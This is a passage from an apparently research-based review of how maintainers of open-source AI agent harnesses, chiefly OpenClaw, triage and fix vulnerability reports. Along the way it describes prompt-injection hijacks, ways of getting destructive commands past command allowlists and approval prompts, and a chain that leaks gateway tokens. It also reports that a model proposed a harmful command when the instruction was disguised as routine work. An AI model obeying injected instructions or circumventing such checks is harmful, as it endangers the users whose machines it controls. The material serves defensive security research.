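None of these projects is a small agent harness, and a small harness may not be flooded with reports. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month. He estimated that each took two to eight hours. At that rate, maintainers with four hours a week could read two to eight reports a month, with little or no time left to fix anything. A harness that still gets one report a month is well below that limit, so the order in which its maintainers handle reports hardly matters.

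It could cross the limit quickly, though. Axios found that the junk reports mostly went to popular projects, but some projects received hundreds at once. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told the reporter, "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this."

### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues also compared programmes that report vulnerabilities in software they don't own. Some send a few selected findings, while others send findings in bulk.

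| Programme | Type | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google) | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero (Google), 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

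Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the figures alone do not show that maintainers ignore bulk reports. Maintainers also had different amounts of time to fix the flaws. The Project Zero count gives the status in February 2022 of reports from 2019 to 2021, whereas the Anthropic and Patch the Planet figures include reports that may have arrived only weeks before the count.

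Invalid reports explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Companies judged 72% of the XBOW reports they had finished reviewing to be genuine. If 72% of all 1,060 reports were genuine, only about 17% of the genuine ones were fixed, compared with 12% of all reports.

The two Anthropic rows make a better comparison because the reports have the same source. Maintainers fixed five times as large a share of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed first as of those it had not. The review may have removed errors that would have wasted maintainers' time, though the firm may also have received the more serious findings. Before language models were finding bugs, syzbot was already sending automated reports about the Linux kernel, and most were unfixed after 90 days.

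In the review's sample of 1,417 coordinated disclosures through the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This is only partly reassuring because the median excludes unfixed flaws, so reports that maintainers never get to don't raise it.

### What an overloaded project never reaches

When valid reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix them, the rule for choosing the next one decides which flaws stay open for good. Suppose a project has eight hours a month for fixes, after the maintainers have read the incoming reports. Every month brings three kinds of work (the numbers are invented):

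- Four minor bugs, each taking two hours and scoring 5.0 on CVSS.
- Two missing login checks, each taking four hours and scoring 9.3.
- One agent hijack, taking eight hours and scoring 7.3 under the cautious vector from the earlier example.

This adds up to 24 hours of work, three times what the maintainers can do.

| Rule | Fixed each month | Never reached |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | Four minor bugs | Login checks and hijacks |
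| Severity first, hijack scored 7.3 | Two login checks | Hijacks and minor bugs |
| Severity first, hijack scored 9.4 | One hijack | Login checks and minor bugs |
| First come, first served | On average, a third of each kind | Nothing, but waits keep growing |

Under first come, first served, the wait for a report is roughly:

wait = (a / c − 1) × m

Here a is the hours of work that arrive each month, c is the hours available each month, and m is the number of months since the overload began. With 24 hours arriving and 8 available, a report that arrives six months into the overload waits a year. The rule is fair to reporters but bad for users, because a missing login check waits as long as a minor bug that arrived on the same day.

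Fixing the most severe flaws first is better, but it depends heavily on a score that two competent analysts can set at either 7.3 or 9.4. The maintainers of this project have so little time that the difference determines whether they ever fix the hijack. If they had time to spare, it would only change the order of two repairs by a few days.

Easiest first is the worst rule for hijacks if the maintainers list the hijack only as an eight-hour repair. If they also list a one-hour containment step, like the one for hijack B, easiest first puts that step at the front of the queue. Ranking by expected loss removed per hour would probably do the same. Under severity first, the step gets the hijack's score of 7.3, so it stays behind the login checks and never gets done.

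Real maintainers don't follow one rule so strictly. Some reports arrive with a patch, and one repair may fix several flaws. The example also assumes that the overload lasts, but a project may find more help, turn reports away or shut down.

curl has moved towards severity first as its load has grown. It released version 8.23.0 a few weeks early in October because of one serious flaw, as Stenberg explained, and fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities in the same release. The team rated that flaw high even though it thought a successful attack very unlikely. This is a clear case of overworked maintainers giving a rare, severe risk priority, although it involved a coding mistake with an ordinary fix.

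Later that month, curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, keeping only the more serious ones private. Its maintainers now also treat more of the least likely problems as ordinary bugs instead of low-severity vulnerabilities. Doing so saves effort with little risk, as long as someone judges the possible harm separately.

### Advice from OpenSSF and CNCF

*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises maintainers on coping with this load. The guide, published in May on behalf of OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), puts the time to evaluate one report at one to eight hours. It recommends that maintainers state what a report must contain, much as OpenClaw's acceptance gate does, and consider requiring a proposed patch. It also suggests that language models could help recognise duplicate reports.

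Most of this reduces the time maintainers spend on bad reports. In the queue example, that would leave more hours for repairs, but the project would need three times as many to clear the queue. Until then, its maintainers would still have to choose which valid reports to address first, and the guide's triage advice doesn't include a rule for ranking them.

Two recommendations affect how a project might treat hijacks. The first is that maintainers publish a threat model, which describes the attacks they are concerned about. The second is that the threat model can exclude any "bizarre and improbable configuration" that users are told never to use. This exclusion is reasonable, and it wouldn't apply to a hijack that works with the default settings. But a maintainer who remembered only the word "improbable" could use it to dismiss rare, severe risks that deserve attention.

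The guide also recommends assessing severity independently, because outsiders and AI models tend to exaggerate it, and considering risk from the position of whoever bears it. A company installing an update bears the risk itself, but the risk from a flaw in a harness falls mostly on its users, so a maintainer following the advice properly would ask how far a hijack could spread among them.

Nobody seems to have measured whether projects that follow the guide handle reports better. Lbath and colleagues looked for evidence on one of its main ideas, requiring proof with each report, and found two bounty programmes that had adopted it, with "no measured effect". Proof may also be a weaker filter now that models can write it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or steps meant to trigger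 a bug), compared with 5.14% of others. A reproducer is still worth asking for, since maintainers didn't reject most of the AI-generated ones.

There is slightly better evidence that including a patch helps get a flaw fixed. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. Patches probably help, but the programme may have written them for the flaws that were easiest to fix. A project that favours reports with patches would also tend to leave until last the attacks that hijack an agent through tools it is allowed to use.

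### What self-reports cannot show

Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported data is noisy. A maintainer may sincerely claim to deal with vulnerabilities immediately and still have a hijack report left unread for a month. People also tend to describe the process they approve of. The interviewee who had noticed others downgrading their CVEs was describing other people's behaviour, so the remark can't show how common the practice is.

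The 2024 survey didn't ask about hijacks, so even honest answers to it can't show whether maintainers underweight them. The curl figures are more reliable, since much of the work behind them is public, but they come from one unusually careful project that doesn't run an agent. Knowing that maintainers are short of time doesn't help much either. A maintainer who spent the week's four hours on a containment step and one who spent them on a new feature could both truthfully report being too busy to fix everything, and only dated records of their work would distinguish them.

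## What advisories and issue trackers record

Advisories and issues are dated, and OpenClaw has hundreds of them, so they avoid some of the problems with asking maintainers what they do. They show fairly well which flaws the maintainers acknowledged, but they reveal much less about which reports the maintainers prioritized, because published records usually leave out rejected reports and how long accepted ones waited.

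### OpenClaw's advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 OpenClaw advisories between January 31 and April 15, 2026, about six a day. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16. Another 150 appeared in the next 12 days, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 followed in March and the first half of April. Zhang and colleagues later found 602 published by May 15.

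Totals for OpenClaw advisories vary with the counting rules. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) reports that public trackers listed a little over 100 by April, while security vendors, using different rules, gave larger totals. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) found 629 among the advisories GitHub had reviewed by September 23, more than for any other project. That figure excludes advisories still awaiting GitHub's review, so subtracting an earlier total from it doesn't give the number published over the summer.

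Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw, once in February and again in April.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command allowlist and approvals | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
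| Tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates commands | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent's context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

Prompt injection enters through the context window, which is everything the model reads during a session. The 11 advisories in that row don't show that hijacks are rare, because each advisory is listed under the component that failed, even if the attack began somewhere else. When injected text leads the model to propose a forbidden command and the allowlist lets it through, the flaw is in the allowlist, so the advisory is one of the 77 in that row.

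Some hijacks need no hidden text. OpenClaw's chat adapters often recognised permitted senders by details that a sender could change, so a stranger could get past the check and instruct the agent to use its tools. The advisories for these flaws are in the row for incoming messages.

Suwansathit and colleagues also marked the places where an attacker can influence what the model takes in. These are the chat channels, plugins and skills, the context window, the model provider and the links between agents, which together account for 161 advisories (34%). Not all 161 describe hijacks, and some hijacks involve other components, such as the allowlist. Anywhere from about a dozen to a few hundred advisories might describe flaws that a hijacker could use.

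The two snapshots fall on either side of a change in OpenClaw's policy. Until late February it excluded all prompt injection, and afterwards it excluded only attacks that bypassed no boundary. Advisories about the context window made up 5 of the first 190 (2.6%) and 6 of the next 280 (2.1%), so their share did not rise. This may suggest that the old wording had not been holding back many such reports, but the numbers are too small to settle much, and an injection that breaks a boundary would probably appear in the row for that boundary anyway.

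The gateway had the most advisories overall and the most rated critical or high, with 7 critical and 47 high, or 45% of its total. The container had 2 critical and 14 high, or 41%. The gateway sits between all the other components, so an attacker who controls it can reach every one of them. Its flaws can affect the whole system and still need only an ordinary repair, so maintainers who fixed them before the 11 in the context window could well have been right.

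### Advisories for other AI software

OpenClaw is unusual enough that its mix of flaws may not be typical. Shifat and colleagues studied a wider set of 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related tools. The advisories covered 133 packages. Of these, 84 were mainly for working with a language model, and another 16 were supporting software, such as databases, that is often used alongside one. The rest had little to do with language models.

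Two of the researchers then hand-labelled a random sample of 100 advisories from the first two groups. They used OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications and could give an advisory more than one label.

| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
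| Improper handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Poisoning of data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in stored embeddings | 1 |

Excessive agency means that the model has more permissions or independence than it should. Ten advisories had both this label and the prompt injection label, so 28 had at least one of the two. In 7 cases, improper output handling applied as well. Shifat and colleagues describe one in which an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments of a tool call, and the software passed them unchecked to a function that ran commands.

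The 18% share and OpenClaw's 2.3% measure different things, because Shifat and colleagues asked whether prompt injection played any part in the attack, while Suwansathit and colleagues asked which component was at fault. Sampling error on the 18% is only about six or seven percentage points either way, so the difference comes mostly from the method or from the software, but nobody has applied both methods to the same advisories to tell which.

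Someone had to read all 100 advisories because weakness labels don't record the model's part in an attack and the advisory form has no other field for it. In the sample, five advisories with the command injection label also involved prompt injection, and eight involved excessive agency. A maintainer or researcher who searches the database by weakness type can't separate those cases from the rest.

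The form does have a severity rating, which allows a rough comparison. The OpenClaw figures come from the 446 advisories for which Zhang and colleagues could recover the vulnerable code. The last column shows the comparison group that Segal and colleagues built from 13,199 reviewed advisories, mostly from 2026, for all kinds of software.

| Severity | OpenClaw | Software mentioning language models | All kinds of software |
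|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3% | 20% | 11% |
| High | 30% | 45% | 39% |
| Medium | 56% | 29% | 42% |
| Low | 11% | 6% | 8% |

A third of OpenClaw's advisories are rated high or critical, compared with about half for software in general and nearly two thirds for the language-model group. The low share is surprising for a program that can run commands on its owner's computer. Intense scrutiny may have turned up many small flaws that nobody would have found, or bothered to publish, in a less famous project. Another possible reason is that OpenClaw trusts anyone who can edit the agent's files, which makes many attacks look less serious.

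The maintainers may also rate flaws in their own software leniently, as one maintainer interviewed in 2024 had seen others do. OpenClaw's ratings come from its maintainers and GitHub's reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues did not reassess them. If hijacks were rated too low, a study that relied on those ratings would not reveal the error.

### What people raise in public

Advisories describe flaws that a project has accepted. Anyone can open a public issue, so issues also include complaints that the project hasn't accepted. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin collected 358 OpenClaw issues with a security label and checked them by hand. Only 180 described a concrete security concern. Of these, 137 were closed and 43 were open at the time of collection.

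The researchers compared the issues with posts from 13 Reddit communities about OpenClaw. Two language models searched more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 and agreed that 1,218 might concern security. The researchers read those posts and kept 162. They also checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, so the search probably missed little.

People on Reddit mostly worried about how they had set the agent up and what it might do. They described gateways open to the internet, agents with too many permissions, and emails or web pages that might take control of the agent. GitHub issues more often concerned specific mistakes in the code, such as input that OpenClaw failed to check. Reddit posts averaged two weaknesses each, compared with about one per GitHub issue. One post complained of an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and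 poor logging.

This does not necessarily mean that the maintainers neglected what users cared about. An issue tracker is for problems that somebody can reproduce and fix, and "a malicious email could take over my agent" is hard to turn into a task. Some of the fear on Reddit may also have come from news stories rather than the posters' own experience. But a disabled sandbox is a real exposure. Users were discussing risks that the vulnerability process was designed to leave out, and OpenClaw's policy treats some loose settings as expected behaviour.

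Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 pieces of advice from the Reddit comments. The most common were to restrict what the agent can access (27%), isolate it from the rest of the computer (17%), and monitor what it does (14%). Another 10% concerned human approval. These are mostly containment steps that work even if the model obeys an attacker. Akhond and colleagues argue that OpenClaw should build them in, because users who give each other this advice are making up for weak defaults.

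Maintainers have adopted some of these ideas through ordinary issues. The complaint in one issue was that poor logging made prompt injection hard to detect, and the fix improved the logs. Another led to an interface that shows users the agent's pending actions and asks for their approval. Neither change repairs a vulnerability in the usual sense, so a researcher who counted only advisories could miss both and underestimate what the project had done about hijacks.

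OpenClaw asks people to report vulnerabilities privately, so the most serious flaws should not be in its public issue tracker. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that their data excludes private disclosures. They also treat the public issues as reports of concerns and didn't test whether attackers could exploit the reported flaws.

### Flaws that never become advisories

Reports closed as out of scope usually produce no advisory, so a project that rejects most hijack reports will have few hijack advisories, however many such flaws it has. Zhang and colleagues note the same gap in their data, which can't include kinds of flaws that OpenClaw's maintainers don't recognise as security problems.

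A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 11 context-window advisories are OpenClaw's only hijack advisories and the other 459 are ordinary flaws. Let k be the chance that a known hijack flaw becomes an advisory, divided by the same chance for an ordinary flaw. The share of hijacks among all known flaws is then:

share = 11 / (11 + 459k)

| Value of k | Hijacks as a share of known flaws |
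|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely to be published) | 2.3% |
| 1/5 | 11% |
| 1/10 | 19% |
| 1/20 | 32% |

Nobody has measured k for OpenClaw or, it seems, for any other harness. A value of 1/10 is plausible for a project that excludes hijacks through permitted tools, but so are much higher and lower values. Counting rejected reports would help, but it would miss flaws that researchers chose not to report after reading the policy.

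How people look for flaws also affects which ones get recorded. Source code audits are good at finding missing checks but often miss attacks that use the program as its developers intended. OpenClaw's first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and much of the later work probably relied on automated tools that also read code. Even a project that accepted every hijack report might therefore publish mostly advisories about coding mistakes.

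Published advisories also make projects look better at fixing flaws than they are. About 80% of the advisories in the data from Shifat and colleagues had a fix when the data was collected. A high figure is expected, because maintainers usually wait for a fix before they publish. If they have accepted a report of a hijack but can't fix the flaw, the advisory may stay in a private draft, which the fix rate doesn't count.

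### Closed issues and fixed problems

Of the 180 OpenClaw issues, 76% were closed. That figure may include problems the maintainers didn't solve, because people and bots also close issues for many other reasons, such as duplication, disagreement or long inactivity.

*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque and Csallner, 2026) shows how misleading closure rates can be. The study covers reports from people who have trouble seeing or reading the tools' interfaces, not security reports, but it includes coding agents, and the same trackers handle other kinds of reports. The table includes the four tools whose reports are on GitHub. Its third column is the product of the first two.

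| Tool | Closed | Completed, as a share of closed reports | Completed, as a share of all reports | Maintainer took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 87% | 66% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude Code | 87% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenCode | 84% | 58% | 49% | 19% |
| Codex | 34% | 67% | 23% | 3% |

GitHub lets people select "completed" as a reason for closing an issue. Copilot and Claude Code closed the same share of their reports, but Copilot marked almost six times as many as completed. Codex has by far the worst figure in the first column, but its completed share is more than twice Claude Code's. Haque and Csallner warn that a report marked as completed may not have led to a fix.

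Bots account for much of the difference. They closed 74% of all Claude Code reports, which is about 85% of the closures. The median report closed by a bot had been open for 29 days, compared with 0.3 days for those closed by people. Haque and Csallner suggest the bots may have been closing inactive reports, but did not examine the bots' rules.

If a project closes inactive issues automatically, reports of hijacks could be closed more often than reports of other flaws. A missing login check has an obvious fix, and each comment or patch keeps the issue active. A report that an agent obeyed a hidden instruction may attract a few sympathetic comments and then go quiet, because nobody knows what to change. The bot would then close it, even though nobody had decided it was unimportant. This is a guess based on a study of accessibility issues, not security ones, and OpenClaw's closures may work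 quite differently.

To learn anything about priority from the 137 closed issues, a researcher would have to find the change, if any, that resolved each one. The researcher would also have to check how long each of the 43 open issues has been open, because one open since February might have been neglected, while two days is too short to tell.

### GitHub's review queue

GitHub's own queue adds another delay, because GitHub has to review a published advisory before it can alert other projects that use the package.

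Between July 2022 and August 2025, GitHub took no more than a day to review 70% of the advisories that came from projects' own GitHub pages, according to Segal and colleagues. In 2026 the wait became much longer. The table gives the median wait for these advisories by the month they entered the reviewed database.

| Month in 2026 | Median wait for review |
|---|---|
| January | 0.4 days |
| May | 5.7 days |
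| July | 29.3 days |
| September | 41.4 days |

The wait for GitHub's review begins when the project publishes its advisory, so maintainers don't cause it. A study that treated GitHub's review date as the disclosure date would make a project look more than a month slower in September than in January, even if its maintainers had worked at the same speed.

The likely cause is volume. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub published 2,903 CVE records in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Growth was fairly steady, at 10% to 16% a quarter. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number, but this still wasn't enough to keep up. Private reports, projects' advisories and requests for CVE numbers had increased together.

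Segal and colleagues consider their data consistent with this explanation but point out that timestamps alone can't prove it. GitHub might also have changed how it reviews advisories, or the advisories might have become harder to check. The medians probably understate the problem, because they include only advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 23. Those still waiting could have been in the queue for longer.

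GitHub seems to have reviewed advisories roughly in the order they arrived. Under the first-come, first-served formula in the earlier queue example, waits this long would arise if advisories began arriving about 50% faster than GitHub could review them around the beginning of May. This is a rough estimate because the actual rates changed from month to month.

If GitHub handles advisories in the order they arrive, one about a hijack that could spread to thousands of machines waits as long as one about a minor bug. Segal and colleagues did not report the waits by severity, so GitHub may have handled some urgent ones sooner. The delay matters less for a harness than for a software library, because GitHub's alerts go to projects that list the affected package as a dependency, while many people install a harness as a finished program and rely on its own update notices.

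### The missing date

A fair test of whether maintainers put hijacks last would compare how long they took to fix hijacks and ordinary flaws of the same severity. The time to fix is simple to define:

time to fix = date of the fix − date of the private report

Published advisories usually omit the date a flaw was first reported. Zhang and colleagues retrieved the publication and update dates of OpenClaw's advisories, along with their severity, weakness type and affected versions, but no report dates. Segal and colleagues also could not observe anything that happened privately before publication.

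Suppose a researcher reports a missing login check on March 1 and the maintainers fix it on March 8. That day they also fix a hijacking flaw that somebody reported on January 1. If they publish both advisories with the new release, the two records have the same dates, and a reader can't tell from them that the first fix took one week and the second more than nine.

Measuring time to fix from the advisory's publication date would be even less accurate. Careful maintainers publish the advisory and the fix together, so their time to fix would be zero. A project that left a hijacking flaw unfixed for nine weeks before publishing would get the same result as one that fixed it overnight.

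Even the date of a fix can be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues couldn't recover the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602 advisories (22%). For those, a researcher might have to use the release date of the first fixed version, which can be later than the date of the code change.

None of these datasets compares fix times for hijacks and ordinary flaws at equal severity. Akhond and colleagues come closest, charting how often and how quickly OpenClaw resolved advisories at each severity level. They found uneven patterns across the levels and concluded that severity alone isn't enough to set priorities. But the charts don't separate hijacks from other flaws, so they can't show whether hijacks took longer to resolve.

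The sample might be too small even if the dates were available. If the 11 context-window advisories had the same mix of severities as OpenClaw's advisories overall, about six would be medium and three high. One difficult repair could greatly change an average of three advisories. To get groups large enough to compare, a researcher would need to read all 470 advisories and identify the hijacks in the other rows, as Shifat and colleagues did for their sample.

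Maintainers could supply most of the missing information, since they can see when a private report arrived and how they answered it. A project could add the arrival date to each advisory and publish a yearly count, by type, of the reports it closed as out of scope, without revealing any unfixed flaw. People who find flaws sometimes publish the dates themselves, and researchers could use those too, although someone who waited months for an answer has more reason to publish than someone who got a fix within a week.

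## What studies of the code show about the fixes

The code change that fixes a flaw is usually public, even when the date of the private report is not, and it shows what the maintainers chose to repair. They can block the reported attack or change the design that allowed it. A redesign usually takes longer, so this choice is also a decision about priorities.

### One assumption behind many advisories

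OpenClaw's command allowlist is a good example. OpenClaw passes commands to a shell, the program that interprets them, and a shell rewrites a command's text before acting on it. But the developers assumed that the original text was enough to identify the program it would start and the options that program would use.

Between February 22 and 24, 2026, the maintainers patched three ways around the allowlist, and Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after each patch. In one attack, the shell joined pieces of text that the filter had read separately. Another used a program that bundles many tools and runs whichever one the command names. The third used a shortened name for a forbidden option, which the program recognized but the filter did not. The project fixed each bug separately, although all three came from the same assumption.

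After the patches, OpenClaw still identified commands by their text. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw either interpret commands the way the shell will or run permitted commands directly, without a shell.

OpenClaw's approval prompts had related problems. According to OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the harness identified an approved command by the text on the user's screen, so a different program could run. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) reported that the prompt could cut off the end of a very long command, so the user would approve the harmless beginning without seeing the rest.

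The flaws in how OpenClaw recognised permitted senders also had a common cause. Developers had written a separate check for each chat app, and 13 advisories describe the same mistake, which was to trust a name that the sender could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13. The repairs mostly deleted code. For Telegram, the maintainers stopped accepting usernames and reversed an automated test that had treated the flaw as correct behaviour. They also wrote a tool to convert users' existing settings to permanent account numbers.

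### The same problem in other agents

In June 2026, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* found that an attacker could get a destructive command past 10 of the 11 open-source agents it examined. Adversa AI sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but others can check the findings because it recorded which versions of the public code it tested and published its test cases.

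The ten agents did not all have a faulty filter. Adversa AI sorted them into four groups:

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that searches the command's text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Fell to all five kinds of attack (Hermes) or missed 16 of 16 and 22 of 23 test cases |
| Filter that first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Missed 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 test cases |
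| No filter, but the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Failed when commands could run automatically |
| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Failed when the user turned the container off |

Five of the ten had a filter that attackers could get around, but only three had one as weak as a plain text search. The attacks also depended on the model proposing the command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this when the instruction looked like routine project work, but not when the researchers asked directly. The command then had to run without a person approving it, which is common in automated testing systems because nobody is present to approve commands.

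Continue, the exception, splits a command into the parts the shell will use and examines any commands nested inside it. It asks the user if the shell would fill in part of the text later or pass the output to another interpreter, and it always blocks a short list of destructive commands. The filter allowed none of 21 bypass attempts to run without a prompt, but Adversa AI found two remaining gaps, in how it handles some nested commands and normally harmless programs that have destructive options.

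Much of this protection comes from the user. In live tests with 24 harmful commands, Continue's default mode either blocked each command or asked the user about it. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, the filter blocked only six, and the other 18 ran or would have run. The default mode also asks about many harmless commands, which gives users a reason to switch to the automatic one.

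### Flaws that combine

A maintainer who rates each report separately can miss what several flaws do together. Suwansathit and colleagues describe such a chain in OpenClaw's gateway:

1. The code that sends messages accepted a gateway address from its caller without checking it.
2. A tool available to the model had the same weakness. A hijacked model could name the attacker's server, and the harness would connect to it and send its login token.
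3. Anyone with that token could change the list of approved commands and then have OpenClaw run a command of their choice.

Each step relied on a check that the developers expected to happen elsewhere. No single part of the program had access to the whole sequence, from the model's tool call to the command on the user's machine.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe the advisories as moderate or high on their own, but the public records do not fully support this. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) rates the tool's address flaw as high, at 7.6. But Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* rates the advisory they cite for the last step as critical, with the maximum score of 10. They may have cited the wrong advisory for this step, because the one they cite describes a different way around the approvals, and GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026) links to a different fix from the one they analysed.

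The 7.6 rating still illustrates the problem, because it counts a high loss of confidentiality from the leaked token but only a low loss of integrity and availability. With the third flaw present, an attacker can use the stolen token to take control of the machine. Conversely, the critical advisory requires an attacker who can already log in to the gateway, and the address flaw provides a way to do so.

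Chains also change which repair is worth most. In an invented example, three flaws each have an expected loss of $1,000 a year by themselves, the chain adds $40,000, and each flaw takes four hours to repair. Judged separately, each repair is worth $250 per hour of work. But repairing any one flaw breaks the chain, so whichever repair is done first is worth $10,250 an hour, and the other two remain worth $250. The easiest link is therefore the best one to repair first, provided attackers have no other way to complete that step.

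Other agents also have chains of weaknesses. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped the components of Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code, marked possible weaknesses, and traced paths from outside input to dangerous operations. They tried an attack along each of the 70 paths and found a working one for 44. The average path passed through 3.83 marked weaknesses in Goose and 2.53 in Aider, but only about one in Cline and MetaGPT. These averages may overstate how much the attacks depended on combining weaknesses, because an attack may not need every weakness on its path.

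Lv and colleagues also propose a way to rank paths:

priority = 0.7 × V − 0.3 × L

V is the total severity of the weaknesses on a path and L is the path's length, each divided by its largest value among the paths. A maintainer could use this to rank a chain of weaknesses above the individual weaknesses in it. But the researchers chose the weights by judgement and tested every path anyway, so they did not show that the ranking saves time.

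### Fixes that leave another way in

A patch can stop the reported attack but leave the same flaw open elsewhere in the code. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) examines a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. PraisonAI could load and run a file of tools from the current folder without the operator's permission. The maintainers added a check to two places that loaded such files but missed a third.

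Garware ran two harmless tests on each version. One repeated the original attack, and the other used the route that the maintainers had missed. Each test also included an authorized action that had to succeed, because otherwise a program that had stopped working would have looked secure.

| PraisonAI version | Original route | Missed route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Open | Open |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Open |
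| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

A maintainer who repeated only the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the flaw was fixed. The attack route that the patch missed later received its own CVE, described as a bypass of that patch.

In five other cases, from Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, Garware observed the flaw before the fix but not after it. Garware did not try a separate route in these tests, so they cannot show how common incomplete fixes are. Garware also chose the cases by hand and called PraisonAI's loading functions directly instead of attacking a running server, and nobody else had replicated the results.

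OpenClaw has had similar gaps. Its normal interface checked whether a connected program had permission to approve commands, but a program without that permission could approve them through a chat message, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026). In July, months after the maintainers had restricted the gateway address, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that another feature could still send login credentials to an address chosen by the model. This flaw was narrower than the earlier one because the address had to be on the same machine.

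*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports 25,113 CVEs with public patches in open-source software generally. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch. The first patch was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of the 25,113) and introduced a new bug in another 119. The true share of incomplete fixes is probably higher, because the records include only those that somebody noticed and linked to the same CVE. PraisonAI's missed route would not count, since it got a separate CVE number.

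AI-written patches could make this worse for maintainers who are short of time. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best three stopped the original attack in over 97% of cases. When the researchers added related attacks and checked that the program still worked, the success rate fell to about half. The benchmark deliberately uses flaws whose cause lies away from the point where the program crashes, so the systems would probably do better on an ordinary mix. Still, a maintainer who checks only that a patch stops the reported attack may accept one that breaks the program or leaves it open to related attacks.

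### Searching the code for repeated mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a project's past flaws can help find later ones. They studied 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 1, 2026, and turned recurring mistakes into rules for two code-scanning tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. They then tested the rules on 217 later advisories, using the code as it was just before each fix.

| Tool | Later flaws detected with standard rules | With the added rules |
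|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

With the added rules, the tools detected 65.5% and 79.0% of the earlier flaws and did about as well on the later ones. The later flaws therefore seem to have followed much the same patterns, which suggests that fixing the earlier flaws had not removed similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. However, researchers may also have looked for patterns they already knew.

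The detection rates are generous because a warning anywhere in a file that the fix changed counted as a detection, even if it concerned something else. When the researchers scanned the whole of OpenClaw, Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. They checked 25 from each, and only six of the 50 (12%) correctly identified the pattern the rule was meant to find. At ten minutes each, checking all the Semgrep warnings would take 579 hours, or almost three years for maintainers who have four hours a week for security. The six correct warnings all came from narrow rules, so a small project would do better to run only narrow rules.

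The tools had the most trouble with incomplete lists of forbidden items. Of 16 such flaws, Semgrep detected six and CodeQL eight with the added rules. A list with a missing entry looks correct unless one knows what should be on it. Vulners' *GHSA-CWJ3-VQPP-PMXR* describes one such case in OpenClaw. The developers kept a list of settings that the model must not change, but they did not update it when the program gained new settings. Listing what the model may change would have been safer, because a forgotten setting would then stay protected.

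### The cost of a patch and of a redesign

How many future bypasses would a redesign have to prevent before it saved the maintainers time? A rough answer is:

n = R / (c × s)

Here n is the number of bypasses that would be reported without the redesign, R is the hours the redesign takes, c is the hours needed to check and patch one bypass, and s is the share of bypasses the redesign prevents.

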